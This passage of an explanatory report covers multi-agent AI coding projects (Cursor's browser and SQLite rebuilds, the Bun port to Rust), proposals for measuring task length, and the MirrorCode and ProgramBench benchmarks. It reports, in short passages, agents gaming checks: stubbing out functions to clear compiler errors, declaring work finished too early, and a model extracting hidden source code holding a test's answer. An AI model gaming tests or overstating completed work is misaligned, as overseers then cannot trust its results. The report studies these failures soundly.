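| One agent with a detailed plan | It lost track and kept declaring success too early |
| Agents that a person started by hand, following a map of dependencies | Work went faster, but the agents couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole |
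| Equal agents sharing one coordination file | They waited for each other and avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan couldn't adapt |
| One lead agent that also did the planning | It had too many roles, stopped starting workers and did the work itself |
| Planners that can start further planners, with workers below them | Lin kept this design |

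The agents had equal status and had to lock the coordination file before changing it. They held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents did only the work of two or three. He then let agents read the file freely and had a change rejected only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still made small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems.

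Carlini's agents were also equals and used locks, but they made progress. One reason is that they locked individual tasks, so no agent had to wait for a shared file. They also had a long list of failing tests, which suits agents that always pick the most obvious next task. Cursor's agents had vaguer instructions to implement the web's technical standards, and some spent their time on features that few websites use. The models were different too, so we can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered.

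In the final design, one planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When the job gets too big, the planner gives part of it to another planner, which can do the same. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, with no information about the larger system and no contact with other agents while it works. When it finishes, it sends the planner a report on what it did, any unexpected findings or concerns, and where it departed from its instructions.

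These reports partly answer Newman's objection that a project loses what its workers learn. The planner receives them throughout the project, so it can build up an understanding of the whole, though only from what the workers include in them.

Lin dropped two forms of quality control that seem essential. The first was an "integrator" agent that reviewed and merged everyone's work. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, like the coordinator in Brooks's account of communication. The second was a requirement that every change leave the code free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could stop the whole system, and many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. When he allowed some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the number of errors stayed low and roughly constant. He suggested a final round of repairs before any release.

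### Criticism of the browser

The agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. When Cursor announced the browser in January, outsiders found that the project was failing its own automatic checks and had no build instructions. Cursor fixed both problems within days, and Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, got the browser running. It displayed Google's home page and his blog legibly but with obvious mistakes, including a huge plus sign next to the search button, and he was still impressed. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported that a Cursor engineer told Fortune he wouldn't delete Chrome for it.

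Cursor had said the agents built the browser from scratch, but they had used existing libraries for parts they could have written themselves. Lin admitted this and blamed his instructions. For a later run, he listed the libraries the agents must not use, which solved the problem. Willison thought the display errors at least showed that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

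A more serious problem for splitting is that the first version, which couldn't run JavaScript, had an architecture that couldn't be extended into a full browser. Lin blamed the specification for this too. That may be fair, but an experienced designer would probably have asked whether JavaScript was coming later. The agents did better when they were told to restructure the code. In a later run, they divided the program into many self-contained packages. This left the code badly broken, but within a few days they had it largely working again, and it compiled much faster.

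In July, Lin wrote that the browser had fallen far short of polished software. The part of Cursor's January work closest to reaching customers was a much smaller change by a long-running agent, which made the company's video rendering 25 times faster. Cursor had merged the code and planned to release it soon. A team of agents had also spent three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, but the result still needed careful review.

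### Conflicting decisions in a database

Cursor's next experiment shows how much damage unstated decisions can do. In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared Cursor's old system with a redesigned one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and never saw SQLite's code or the finished program. Lin scored both systems on hidden tests containing millions of database queries with known answers.

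The difference was greatest with xAI's model Grok 4.5 in every role.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes saved in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

Three of the old system's 54 packages were for SQL, the database query language. Planners with no information about one another had built the same thing in different ways, which is Yan's Flappy Bird problem on a larger scale. In the new system, planners have to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. This is close to Parnas's advice to give each module one decision to hide.

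Other changes dealt with decisions that still clashed. Agents record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked link to its document. When two workers change the same lines, a third agent merges their work, because the workers tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own. Agents may change central code outside their own task if they leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for it find the comment and update their code.

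After four hours, the new system passed between 73 and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11 and 77%. Given more time, the new system reached 100% with every combination of models. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old system also eventually reached 100%, but it used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, compared with 9,908 for the new system.

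Both systems used the same models and had the same time, so the improvement came from how they organised the work. But Lin changed many things at once, so it is unclear which helped most. The models may also have learned a lot about SQLite in training, since its source code is public. Lin didn't grade a single agent under the same conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how much splitting the work contributes. Later controlled comparisons tried to measure this.

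The costs suggest that planning was the difficult part of the work, since a much cheaper model could write most of the code once a strong model had made the decisions. The workers cost $9,373 when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 filled every role, but $411 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's Composer 2.5 did the tasks. The planner accounted for about two-thirds of the second run's $1,339 total, although it produced only a small fraction of the tokens.

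### Bun, a port in everyday use

The largest of these projects to go into everyday use was a port, a translation of an existing program into another language. The program was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig code, and its developers kept having to fix memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler would have rejected. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner ported it to Rust in 11 days in May with up to 64 agents at a time. The agents used an early version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

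He began by talking with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out when the program could safely free each piece of memory, and recorded this in a table for the other agents. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers didn't see the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Anthropic has found it much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

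The first attempt at the full translation went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or erased the others' work. Sumner banned those commands and later split the agents among four copies. When the translation was finished, nothing worked yet. Resolving circular dependencies between packages revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which became the next list of tasks. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

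After that, the agents worked through Bun's own tests, and the number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version once it passed every test on all six platforms. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. *Bun 1.4* (2026) announced the first stable release in Rust on 20 August.

Sumner estimated that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code well a year, or about 6,000 hours (36 person-months) in total. The agents' work cost $165,000 at list prices. The estimate averages about four hours of human work for each of the 1,448 files, including all the later debugging. In May 2026, no agent could have been expected to complete a 6,000-hour task in one go, but agents could readily handle four-hour tasks.

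He also listed 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port and no longer did. In one, an agent had entered a temporary value of 64 for the size of a storage block and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but no later phase did. The original size was 2,048 in places, and real projects ran into the lower limit.

### Why ports divide so well

In a port, the old program already settles nearly all the design decisions that Yan worried about. According to Anthropic (2026), such projects also suit agents because the work consists of thousands of separate files, the old code specifies exactly what each agent must produce, and every compiler error or failed test becomes the next task.

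A faithful port also avoids much of the problem that Naur described. Sumner kept the new code's structure so close to the Zig original that anyone who understood the old version could understand the new one. The human team's knowledge of the program therefore still applied, even though agents had written every line. Bun is strong evidence that agents can divide up years of implementation work, but it provides little evidence about whether they can divide up design.

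Another port at Anthropic involved more design work. Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs team, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He wrote a design document instead of a translation table, ran the whole port, discarded the result, improved the rules and started again. He kept the third version. Agents make it easy to start over, which removes one of the reasons Conway gave for teams keeping their first design. The tool had no suitable tests, so Krieger had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic tasks in both versions and compared the results. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and spent four nights running them and fixing what failed.

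Anthropic says its own developers, working individually, ported ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines of code each in about a month. devtake mentions AI-assisted projects elsewhere, including a two-week port of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, an independent browser. Ports may be the first kind of month-long project that people routinely hand to teams of agents.

### What people still had to supply

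In all these projects, someone who knew the subject well did considerable work that the headline figures leave out. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when he saw a recurring mistake. Lin's system ran for a week without intervention, but only after he had tried and abandoned several designs. Anthropic advises developers to spend most of their own time at the start of a port, on the rules and a trial run. Neither Carlini nor Lin reported how long he had worked, so nobody can calculate how much human labour the agents saved.

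People had also supplied something to check each result against: GCC for the compiler, a detailed manual for the database and Bun's own tests for Bun. In April, Yan (2026) returned to his earlier argument in *Multi-Agents*, saying that the compiler and browser projects had simple goals that a program could verify, which most real software lacks. Few projects by Cognition's customers are likely to have another finished version to compare against.

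Yan still saw little real use of agents that write code in parallel. He had more success when one agent wrote all the code and others advised it or reviewed its work. Cognition's review agent found an average of two bugs per set of changes that Devin submitted, and about 58% of the bugs were severe. The reviewer worked best when it wasn't given Devin's reasoning. This is an exception to Yan's 2025 rule that agents should share as much context as possible, and it matches Sumner's experience with reviewers.

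Cognition had also started to let one Devin split a larger job among several others, aiming to handle a week's work instead of an afternoon's. The managing agent often gave overly detailed instructions about code it had little context on, and wrote them as if the other agents had the same context it did. The other agents didn't report discoveries that should have changed what the rest were doing, unless Cognition specifically built this in. Yan thought models had never needed to do this in training and that later ones would improve. Cursor's design documents, introduced three months later, are one way to pass on such discoveries, but the evidence that they work so far comes from a database whose manual already described what every part should do.

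## Spring 2026: The proposal to measure projects by how briefly each worker can take part

By spring 2026, agents working in sessions of a few hours had written programs that would take one person many months. Perhaps the agents had become far more capable than METR's tests suggested. Or perhaps the programs weren't really long tasks, because people with a few days each could have built them in the same way. Deciding between these explanations requires a measure of a project's length other than the time one person would take. Researchers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed two such measures that spring.

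### Why longer projects may divide better

In March, Cotra argued that tasks become easier to divide as they get longer. Her example of a one-hour task is debugging a single failing test. Several people can't share this, because each step, such as printing a value or reading an error message, depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job, such as building a simple browser game, has components, but they depend on each other. The rules of the game, for instance, depend on how the graphics work. One person can probably finish the game fastest, making a hundred small decisions along the way.

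A design document and a list of separate jobs start to help when a project takes a month. An online shop, for example, may be built fastest if one person writes the checkout while another writes the page for managing stock. Projects of several person-years nearly always need a team with separate milestones.

On this view, hardly any task takes a year in the sense that fixing a simple bug takes an hour, though Cotra allowed that a mathematician's year on one hard conjecture might be an exception. She suspected that most large software projects were "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that is entirely true, agents that can consistently do tasks of about 80 hours should be able to make steady progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, other agents would do the pieces, and with good records no single agent would need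 to understand the whole project.

Human experience supports this less than it seems to, because the very long projects that people finish are mostly ones that a team could divide. The members of those teams have also usually worked together for months, and the same projects might divide badly among newcomers.

Cotra thought the extreme version probably wouldn't work, because even on projects with careful records, people benefit a lot from a sense of the whole project that the records don't capture. She guessed that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense might take two months. At that ratio, the longest piece of a 1,000-hour project would be about 334 hours of planning. Splitting the project would then save only log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings of the time horizon, which take less than six months at the recent pace.

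An agent also needs a longer time horizon to complete tasks consistently. If its success rate fell with task length as slowly as Opus 4.6's, it would need a 50% horizon of about 800 hours to complete 80-hour tasks 80% of the time.

Still, Cotra expected splitting to work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they can do far more documentation and task-tracking than a human team would put up with. The two months of planning might also be split, since Cursor's planners were already handing parts of their planning to other planners.

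### Team time

METR measures a task by its solo time, the time one person needs to do it alone. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, proposed that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better guide to a task's difficulty. Cotra gives his example of counting every mention of a horse in *Anna Karenina*. One reader might need ten hours, but 300 readers could divide the pages and finish in a minute or two. The count takes one reader as long as a ten-hour debugging session, but it is clearly an easier task.

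Solo and team time have been very similar in METR's tests, partly because the longest tasks took only about 20 hours and partly because METR chose tasks that are hard to divide. For longer projects, the two could differ a lot. If team time grows only with the square root of solo time beyond one week, agents that can handle twice the team time can handle four times the solo time. The solo time they can handle would then double twice as often as before.

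Cotra therefore thought the solo horizon might soon grow faster than exponentially, which made it very hard to put an upper limit on what agents could do by the end of the year. Kokotajlo had predicted a similar acceleration for a different reason, which was that agents would run out of new skills to learn.

A short team time doesn't guarantee that agents in fresh sessions can do the work. Members of a human team talk to each other, and most stay until the project ends, so they keep learning about it. Team time measures how much of the work can happen at once, not whether someone new to the project could take over halfway.

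### Tasks that agents can check for themselves

The other proposal came from a discussion of an essay by Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research. Greenblatt looked at software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't require ideas beyond those already on the internet. He estimated that agents' 50% horizon was about 20 times as long on these tasks as on METR's suite, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4.

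Multiplying the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 by 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, and multiplying by 100 gives about seven months. Greenblatt estimated one month to several years for publicly available models on 1 March, if the agents could spend about as much as a human would cost. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

Greenblatt attributed the long horizons to how agents work on such tasks. An agent first writes a set of tests, then spends a huge amount of effort improving the program until it passes them. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a test exposes it and the agent tries something else. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't affect them all. He thought that an agent able to notice and recover from all its mistakes could work on tasks of any length, and that for this reason the horizon was already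 growing faster than exponentially on easily checked work.

Easy checking helps agents both because companies can train them on such tasks and because they can correct themselves while they work. Greenblatt compared three groups of tasks: those an agent can check for itself, those that only the company training it can readily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Agents seemed to do much better on the first group than on the second, and the gap between the second and third was smaller. If he is right, easy checking helps more by letting agents correct themselves than by letting companies train them.

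Some programs are hard to improve step by step even with good tests. Greenblatt's examples include algorithm-heavy software and distributed systems, in which several computers have to work together correctly. Much other software involves many different tasks that simply need doing, and an agent can make progress on these one at a time.

### Greenblatt's own projects

Greenblatt had also written an orchestrator and tried it on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each. By his estimate, the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. The prompts and settings made surprisingly little difference.

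These figures aren't time horizons, because a horizon concerns tasks that an agent finishes, and these agents did between 1% and a third of each project. Greenblatt also kept the projects secret, so outsiders can't check his estimate. But he gave the agents little help. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, much of which he could reuse, and then occasionally reminded them of their priorities and told them to keep going and to clean up their code.

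They needed these reminders because they often chose the wrong thing to work on next and tended to declare the job finished before trying any difficult improvements. The code was also low quality. Greenblatt later found methods that he thought would have made most of it acceptable, though still not great.

He expected large benefits if a person spent 15 minutes every day or so giving the agents advice. Many of their mistakes were obvious even to somebody who knew little about the project, because the agents had lost track of the project as a whole. This complicates Newman's view that a project depends on understanding that builds up over months, since a person who took part only briefly could see at least some of what the agents had missed. However, the agents weren't very good at using such advice.

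The agents did much less well on an AI research problem that was also easy to check. They had to improve something that experts had already optimised, and Greenblatt estimated that they made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and wasted a lot of time waiting for experiments. So being easy to check wasn't enough for the agents to make months of progress when the work also needed good ideas.

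### How long does each person need?

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay doubted that the software projects were long tasks. The commenter wrote that an AI allowed unlimited computing power should be compared with an unlimited supply of people who each work on the project for only T hours. The question is then how small T can be before they can no longer do the job.

Rebuilding an existing program is the clearest case. Someone who has never seen the project can pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, and change the new code until the test passes without breaking any others. The commenter thought a person with a few days could reliably make progress this way, and that a project might need only a moderate number of such stints. Searching for security holes is similar, because different people can look in different places and then follow up the most promising leads.

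A huge team of such people would probably make many mistakes that the tests didn't cover and write code that was hard to maintain. Agents that rebuild programs fail in much the same way, as they did with the C compiler. The commenter concluded that the agents' horizon on these projects might really be a few days or a week, and that agents did well mainly because the work was easy to delegate.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, but he had in mind a computing budget between 1% and 100% of what people would cost, not an unlimited one. He therefore gave a more precise version of the measure, the decomposed time horizon. An AI has a decomposed horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team of humans in which each person works for one week before handing over to someone else. The team's total labour can't exceed about 100 times what the project would normally take.

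The human team does better with longer turns, so the AI becomes less likely to match it as T rises. The horizon is the value of T at which the AI has a 50% chance of matching the team. The limit on labour rules out relays that succeed only by using an absurd number of people. Also, if an hour's worth of work costs a hundredth as much when an agent does it as when a person does, 100 times the labour costs about as much as doing the project normally.

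No one has measured a decomposed horizon with real people on projects of this size, and doing so could be very expensive. For a 167-hour project, the limit is 16,700 hours of labour, more than six times the total for all timed human attempts in METR's 2025 paper. The relay experiments at Ought used turns of only ten minutes. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog guessed that an orchestrator could divide most tasks into eight-hour pieces, but called this a weak guess.

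### One project, three lengths

Suppose one person can build an online shop in 167 hours: 27 hours to design it, 24 hours for each of five parts, and 20 hours to join the parts. None of these seven tasks can be split between people. Newcomers need six minutes to catch up on each hour of earlier work they have to understand.

One person working alone takes 167 hours. In a team, one person designs the shop in 27 hours, then five people each spend 2.7 hours reading the design and 24 hours writing a part. The designer follows their progress and afterwards joins the parts in 20 hours. The team finishes in about 74 hours, and adding more people doesn't reduce that.

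In a relay, the designer leaves after finishing the design, so a newcomer has to join the parts. The newcomer spends 14.7 hours catching up on 147 hours of work and 20 hours joining the parts, about 35 hours in total. Everyone else needs less time, so people with 35 hours each can build the shop. Together they work about 195 hours, only 17% more than one person would. An agent that built the shop would have done a month's work, but on the commenter's measure it would have matched people who had less than a week each.

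Other projects with the same solo time can look completely different:

| Project that takes one person 167 hours | Team time | Shortest turn that works |
|---|---|---|
| 167 unrelated bugs | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| The online shop | 74 hours | 35 hours |
| One fault whose clues appear one after another | 167 hours | About 17 hours |

The single fault is the case that separates team time from the decomposed horizon. As with METR's debugging example, a team can't speed it up, but one person can take over from another if the notes are good enough. The difficulty is that each newcomer has more to read than the last. If catching up takes a fraction r of all the useful work so far, then n people with T hours each complete

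(T/r) · (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

hours of useful work. This never exceeds T/r, however many people take part.

At six minutes per hour, r is 0.1. With turns of 16 hours, the relay gets stuck just short of 160 hours, because newcomers spend their whole turn reading. With turns of 20 hours, 18 people find the fault, using a little over twice the normal labour. So slightly longer turns can allow a failing relay to succeed, and the limit of 100 times the normal labour hardly matters. Ought's longest relay may have failed for a similar reason.

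### Agents as relay workers

Greenblatt expected that agents might soon be exceptionally good at such relays, perhaps better than any human, because they can leave notes for one another and quickly pick up the state of a project. He thought they were already extremely good compared with people at taking in a complicated situation from a reasonably clear written account.

In the example of the single fault, an agent that needed only 36 seconds to read each hour of earlier work would have an r of 0.01. It could finish in turns worth just under two hours of human work each, while people need turns of about 17 hours. Faster reading helps less with the online shop. It shortens the last person's turn from 35 hours to about 21.5, but the design still takes 27 hours and becomes the longest piece.

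This makes the decomposed horizon harder to interpret. An agent that matches people with 17 hours each might be as good at debugging as they are, or it might be much worse but get up to speed faster. These two kinds of agent would perform very differently on a task with little to read and a lot to work out. Greenblatt also thought the measure made it harder to predict an AI's practical effects, even if it was more consistent across kinds of work. As an alternative, he suggested keeping METR's measure and reporting a separate horizon for each kind of task.

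Greenblatt thought that an AI with a decomposed horizon of about a week could speed up AI research a lot, because it could take on much larger projects by using more labour. He thought an ordinary horizon of a week would matter much less. He was unsure how much more labour the tasks he cared about would need. The commenter expected the extra labour to be fairly small for the software projects under discussion, because they are much easier to divide than the problems in older experiments with very short turns.

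### What the two sides disagree about

Despite their different numbers, Greenblatt and the commenter both thought that the decomposed horizon on easily checked projects might be only days, that recent progress was a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, and that agents were weaker at less straightforward work. The commenter forecast that even a conservative extrapolation of time horizons would leave only two to four years until AI could strictly outperform people on projects done entirely by computer.

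Greenblatt attributed the agents' success mainly to the work being easy to check, while the commenter attributed it mainly to the work being easy to delegate. These properties often go together. A rebuilt program, for example, has a clear test for each feature, and those tests also divide the work into small jobs. Greenblatt also distinguished incremental work from work that requires understanding the whole project, which brings his view closer to the commenter's.

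The two explanations lead to different expectations for work that is hard to delegate. If agents succeed because they can recover from their mistakes, the rapid growth Greenblatt saw on easily checked tasks should spread to other tasks once agents can notice mistakes without a test. If they succeed because workers new to the project can do each piece, growth should remain slower wherever one worker has to understand the whole project. The commenter expected AI to learn less on the job, help most with tasks that divide easily, and depend on close human involvement for longer.

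Cotra's position is partly separate from this dispute. She expected large projects in general to divide better than small ones, including those without a finished program to copy, while the commenter's argument was strongest for projects that had one. Both could be right about rebuilding software and still disagree about a new product, where somebody has to decide what the pieces should be.

One could test the disagreement by giving agents two programs with equally good tests and the same solo time, one made up of many independent commands and the other a distributed system. Greenblatt and the commenter would probably both expect agents to do better on the first. A large gap would favour the commenter's explanation, because both programs would be equally easy to check.

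### The forecasts in December 2026

In January, Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon on METR's tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 came out, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The 40-hour working week that Faisal reported in November is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would take almost five months to go from 40 to 100 hours.

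The true horizon may be higher. If the human times were wrong by the largest factor ErnestScribbler considered, 40 hours would become 92, still slightly under 100. Cotra later calculated that extending the trend since 2024 would have given about 43 hours, which is more accurate than either of her guesses. METR also changed its tasks during the year, so the comparison is only rough.

The doubling time has stayed steady, so there is no sign yet of the steepening that Cotra thought a gap between solo and team time might cause. But solo and team time should stay close on METR's tasks anyway. Any steepening that comes from work being easier to divide should appear first in large ordinary projects, which METR's suite mostly leaves out.

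Cheating by agents also made horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating attempts more often than in any public model it had tested with its standard setup, and the result depended heavily on how it counted them. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Cheating is also a problem for Greenblatt's explanation of long horizons, because an agent that spends months improving a program against a test has many chances to find a way around the test.

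Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, meaning that a company could fire all its technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's November study of Anthropic as finding a speed-up of about two times, with no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. A simple extrapolation suggested that AI might be less than a year away from improving itself without human help, which would be too late for Cotra's forecast. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative.

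Greenblatt had forecast a horizon of years to decades on easily checked tasks by the end of 2026. Multiplying a 40-hour horizon by his factors of 20 and 100 gives about five months and two years of work, so the forecast is right only if the gap is closer to 100. The port of Bun, which Sumner estimated at three person-years, is an example of the right size. But Sumner supervised it closely, and one success doesn't establish a 50% success rate. MirrorCode, Epoch AI's collection of program-rebuilding tasks, allows a more systematic test.

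He was probably too optimistic about ordinary work inside AI companies. In spring, he thought horizons on randomly chosen company tasks were only 2 or 3 times shorter than METR's and that this gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam's November figures showed a gap more than ten times as large, and it was widening. Naam's method may account for part of the difference, but probably not all.

Agents also remained weak at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Greenblatt and the commenter had expected weaknesses of this kind. Such tasks can be hard to check and hard to hand to a stranger, so we can't tell from these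 results which problem holds agents back.

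## April to autumn 2026: Tests of whether AI can rebuild whole programs

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether an agent can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. In the first results, the best agent on MirrorCode rebuilt 56% of the programs, while no agent on ProgramBench fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. The agents on ProgramBench had less information and usually stopped after a few dollars' worth of work, which probably explains much of the difference. It is harder to decide whether rebuilding a program is one long task or many short ones.

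### How MirrorCode works

METR funded the MirrorCode benchmark and developed it with Epoch AI. In April, Rein (2026) announced early results in *MirrorCode* as evidence that AI "can already do some weeks-long coding tasks", and the full version followed in June. It consists of 25 command-line programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and compression programs. An agent gets the original program's documentation and can run the program on any input, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. It has to write a new program whose output matches the original's exactly.

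Epoch AI has hundreds to thousands of tests for each program. The agent can see about two-thirds of them and score its code against them at any time. The rest are hidden, because an agent that saw every test could pass them all with a table of stored answers. A program counts as solved only if the agent's version passes every test, including the hidden ones. Epoch AI scores the code in a separate environment without the original program, so an agent can't hand in a wrapper that runs it. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

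### gotree and the 19-day run

The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. That range, 80 to 680 working hours, includes a month of work. The agent cost between 37 cents and about $3 for each hour a person would have needed.

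The human figure is an estimate, and the upper end of its range is more than eight times the lower end. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing one for an obscure command that edits dates. Gotree therefore counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule, although few users would notice the difference.

A single success on a task of this length isn't very surprising. METR's curve for the earlier Opus 4.6 gives about a 24% chance of success on an 80-hour task and 8% on a 680-hour one. The scores for the whole benchmark are better evidence. In June, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored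 about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

All the models could reliably rebuild small programs, but none could rebuild any of the large ones. Opus 4.7's score of 56% means it rebuilt 14 of the 25 programs. Ten of the 25 are small, so if it rebuilt all of those, it rebuilt only about four of the other 15. Much of its score therefore comes from programs too small to count as a month of work. The Decoder reports that failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so many were close to succeeding.

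One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days, more than 30 times as long as the gotree run, and cost $2,600, with no human involved. It apparently didn't produce a complete program, since no model solved a large one. Agents can evidently keep working for weeks, but as of June they couldn't finish weeks of human work on the largest programs.

Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard that leaves out the small programs. Agents write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. They get three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The leaderboard's scores aren't comparable with those from June, which covered all 25 programs, mostly with budgets of 1 billion tokens and no time limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since June, and these may not fail on large programs as the earlier ones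 did.

### One long run or many short ones

Work on a large program overflows an agent's context window. MirrorCode handles this with compaction, which generally means replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary so the agent can continue working.

Each attempt is formally one long run by a single agent. Nobody divides the program in advance, and there is no orchestrator or subagent. But after a compaction, the agent is in much the same position as a new worker with good notes. It has a summary of the earlier work, the code so far, the documentation and the visible tests, and it can still run the original program. The main differences are that the same model writes and reads the notes, and that some of the recent conversation may survive.

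When a run succeeds after many compactions, agents could probably complete that project in successive sessions. The run provides no evidence about whether agents could work on parts of the project in parallel, or whether one agent could write useful briefs for others.

### Why ProgramBench looked so different

In May 2026, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues) tested nine models on a similar task. Its 200 open-source programs range from small utilities to the SQLite database, the FFmpeg video converter and the PHP interpreter. Agents again get the documentation and a program they can run but not read, and they have no internet access. No run passed all of a program's tests. The best model, again Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%).

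| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Needed to count as solved | Every test | Every test |
| Limit per attempt | Mostly 1 billion tokens, no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| What Opus 4.7 spent | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
| Best score | 56% | 0% |

Both benchmarks have a strict scoring rule. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per program. If a rebuilt program had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each one, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, because one missing feature can cause many tests to fail. The best version of gotree would count as a failure on either benchmark. But the strict rule can't explain why agents rarely passed even 95% of the tests on ProgramBench.

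The size of the programs doesn't explain much either. The largest has 2.7 million lines, and nobody expected an agent to rebuild that in six hours. But half the programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, about half the length of gotree, and the smallest has 212.

The missing tests probably matter more. On ProgramBench, an agent has to think up inputs, run the original program on them and compare the results itself. Four of the models spent 23 to 34% of their actions on this. In principle they could discover any behaviour this way, but nothing showed them which behaviours they had overlooked.

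The agents also stopped early, handing in their programs before reaching either limit in 98% of the runs. Opus 4.7 spent about a 66th of what it spent on gotree, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made an average of only 16 calls, writing nearly all its code in one of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. That seems right, but an agent will also stop if it wrongly believes it has finished. On MirrorCode, it can catch this mistake by checking the visible tests and seeing, for example, that 200 still fail.

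More persistence wouldn't have been enough without that kind of feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, cost $27 per program, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, and passed 95% of the tests on only 1.6% of the programs. No one has yet compared the same model on the same programs and budget with and without visible tests.

Some of the tests may also have been unfair, because the agent that wrote them could read the source code and might have tested behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. Vetto made *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks, to address problems it found in its own audit of the original. The revision adds checks for duplicated tests, faulty environments, unfair requirements and ways to cheat.

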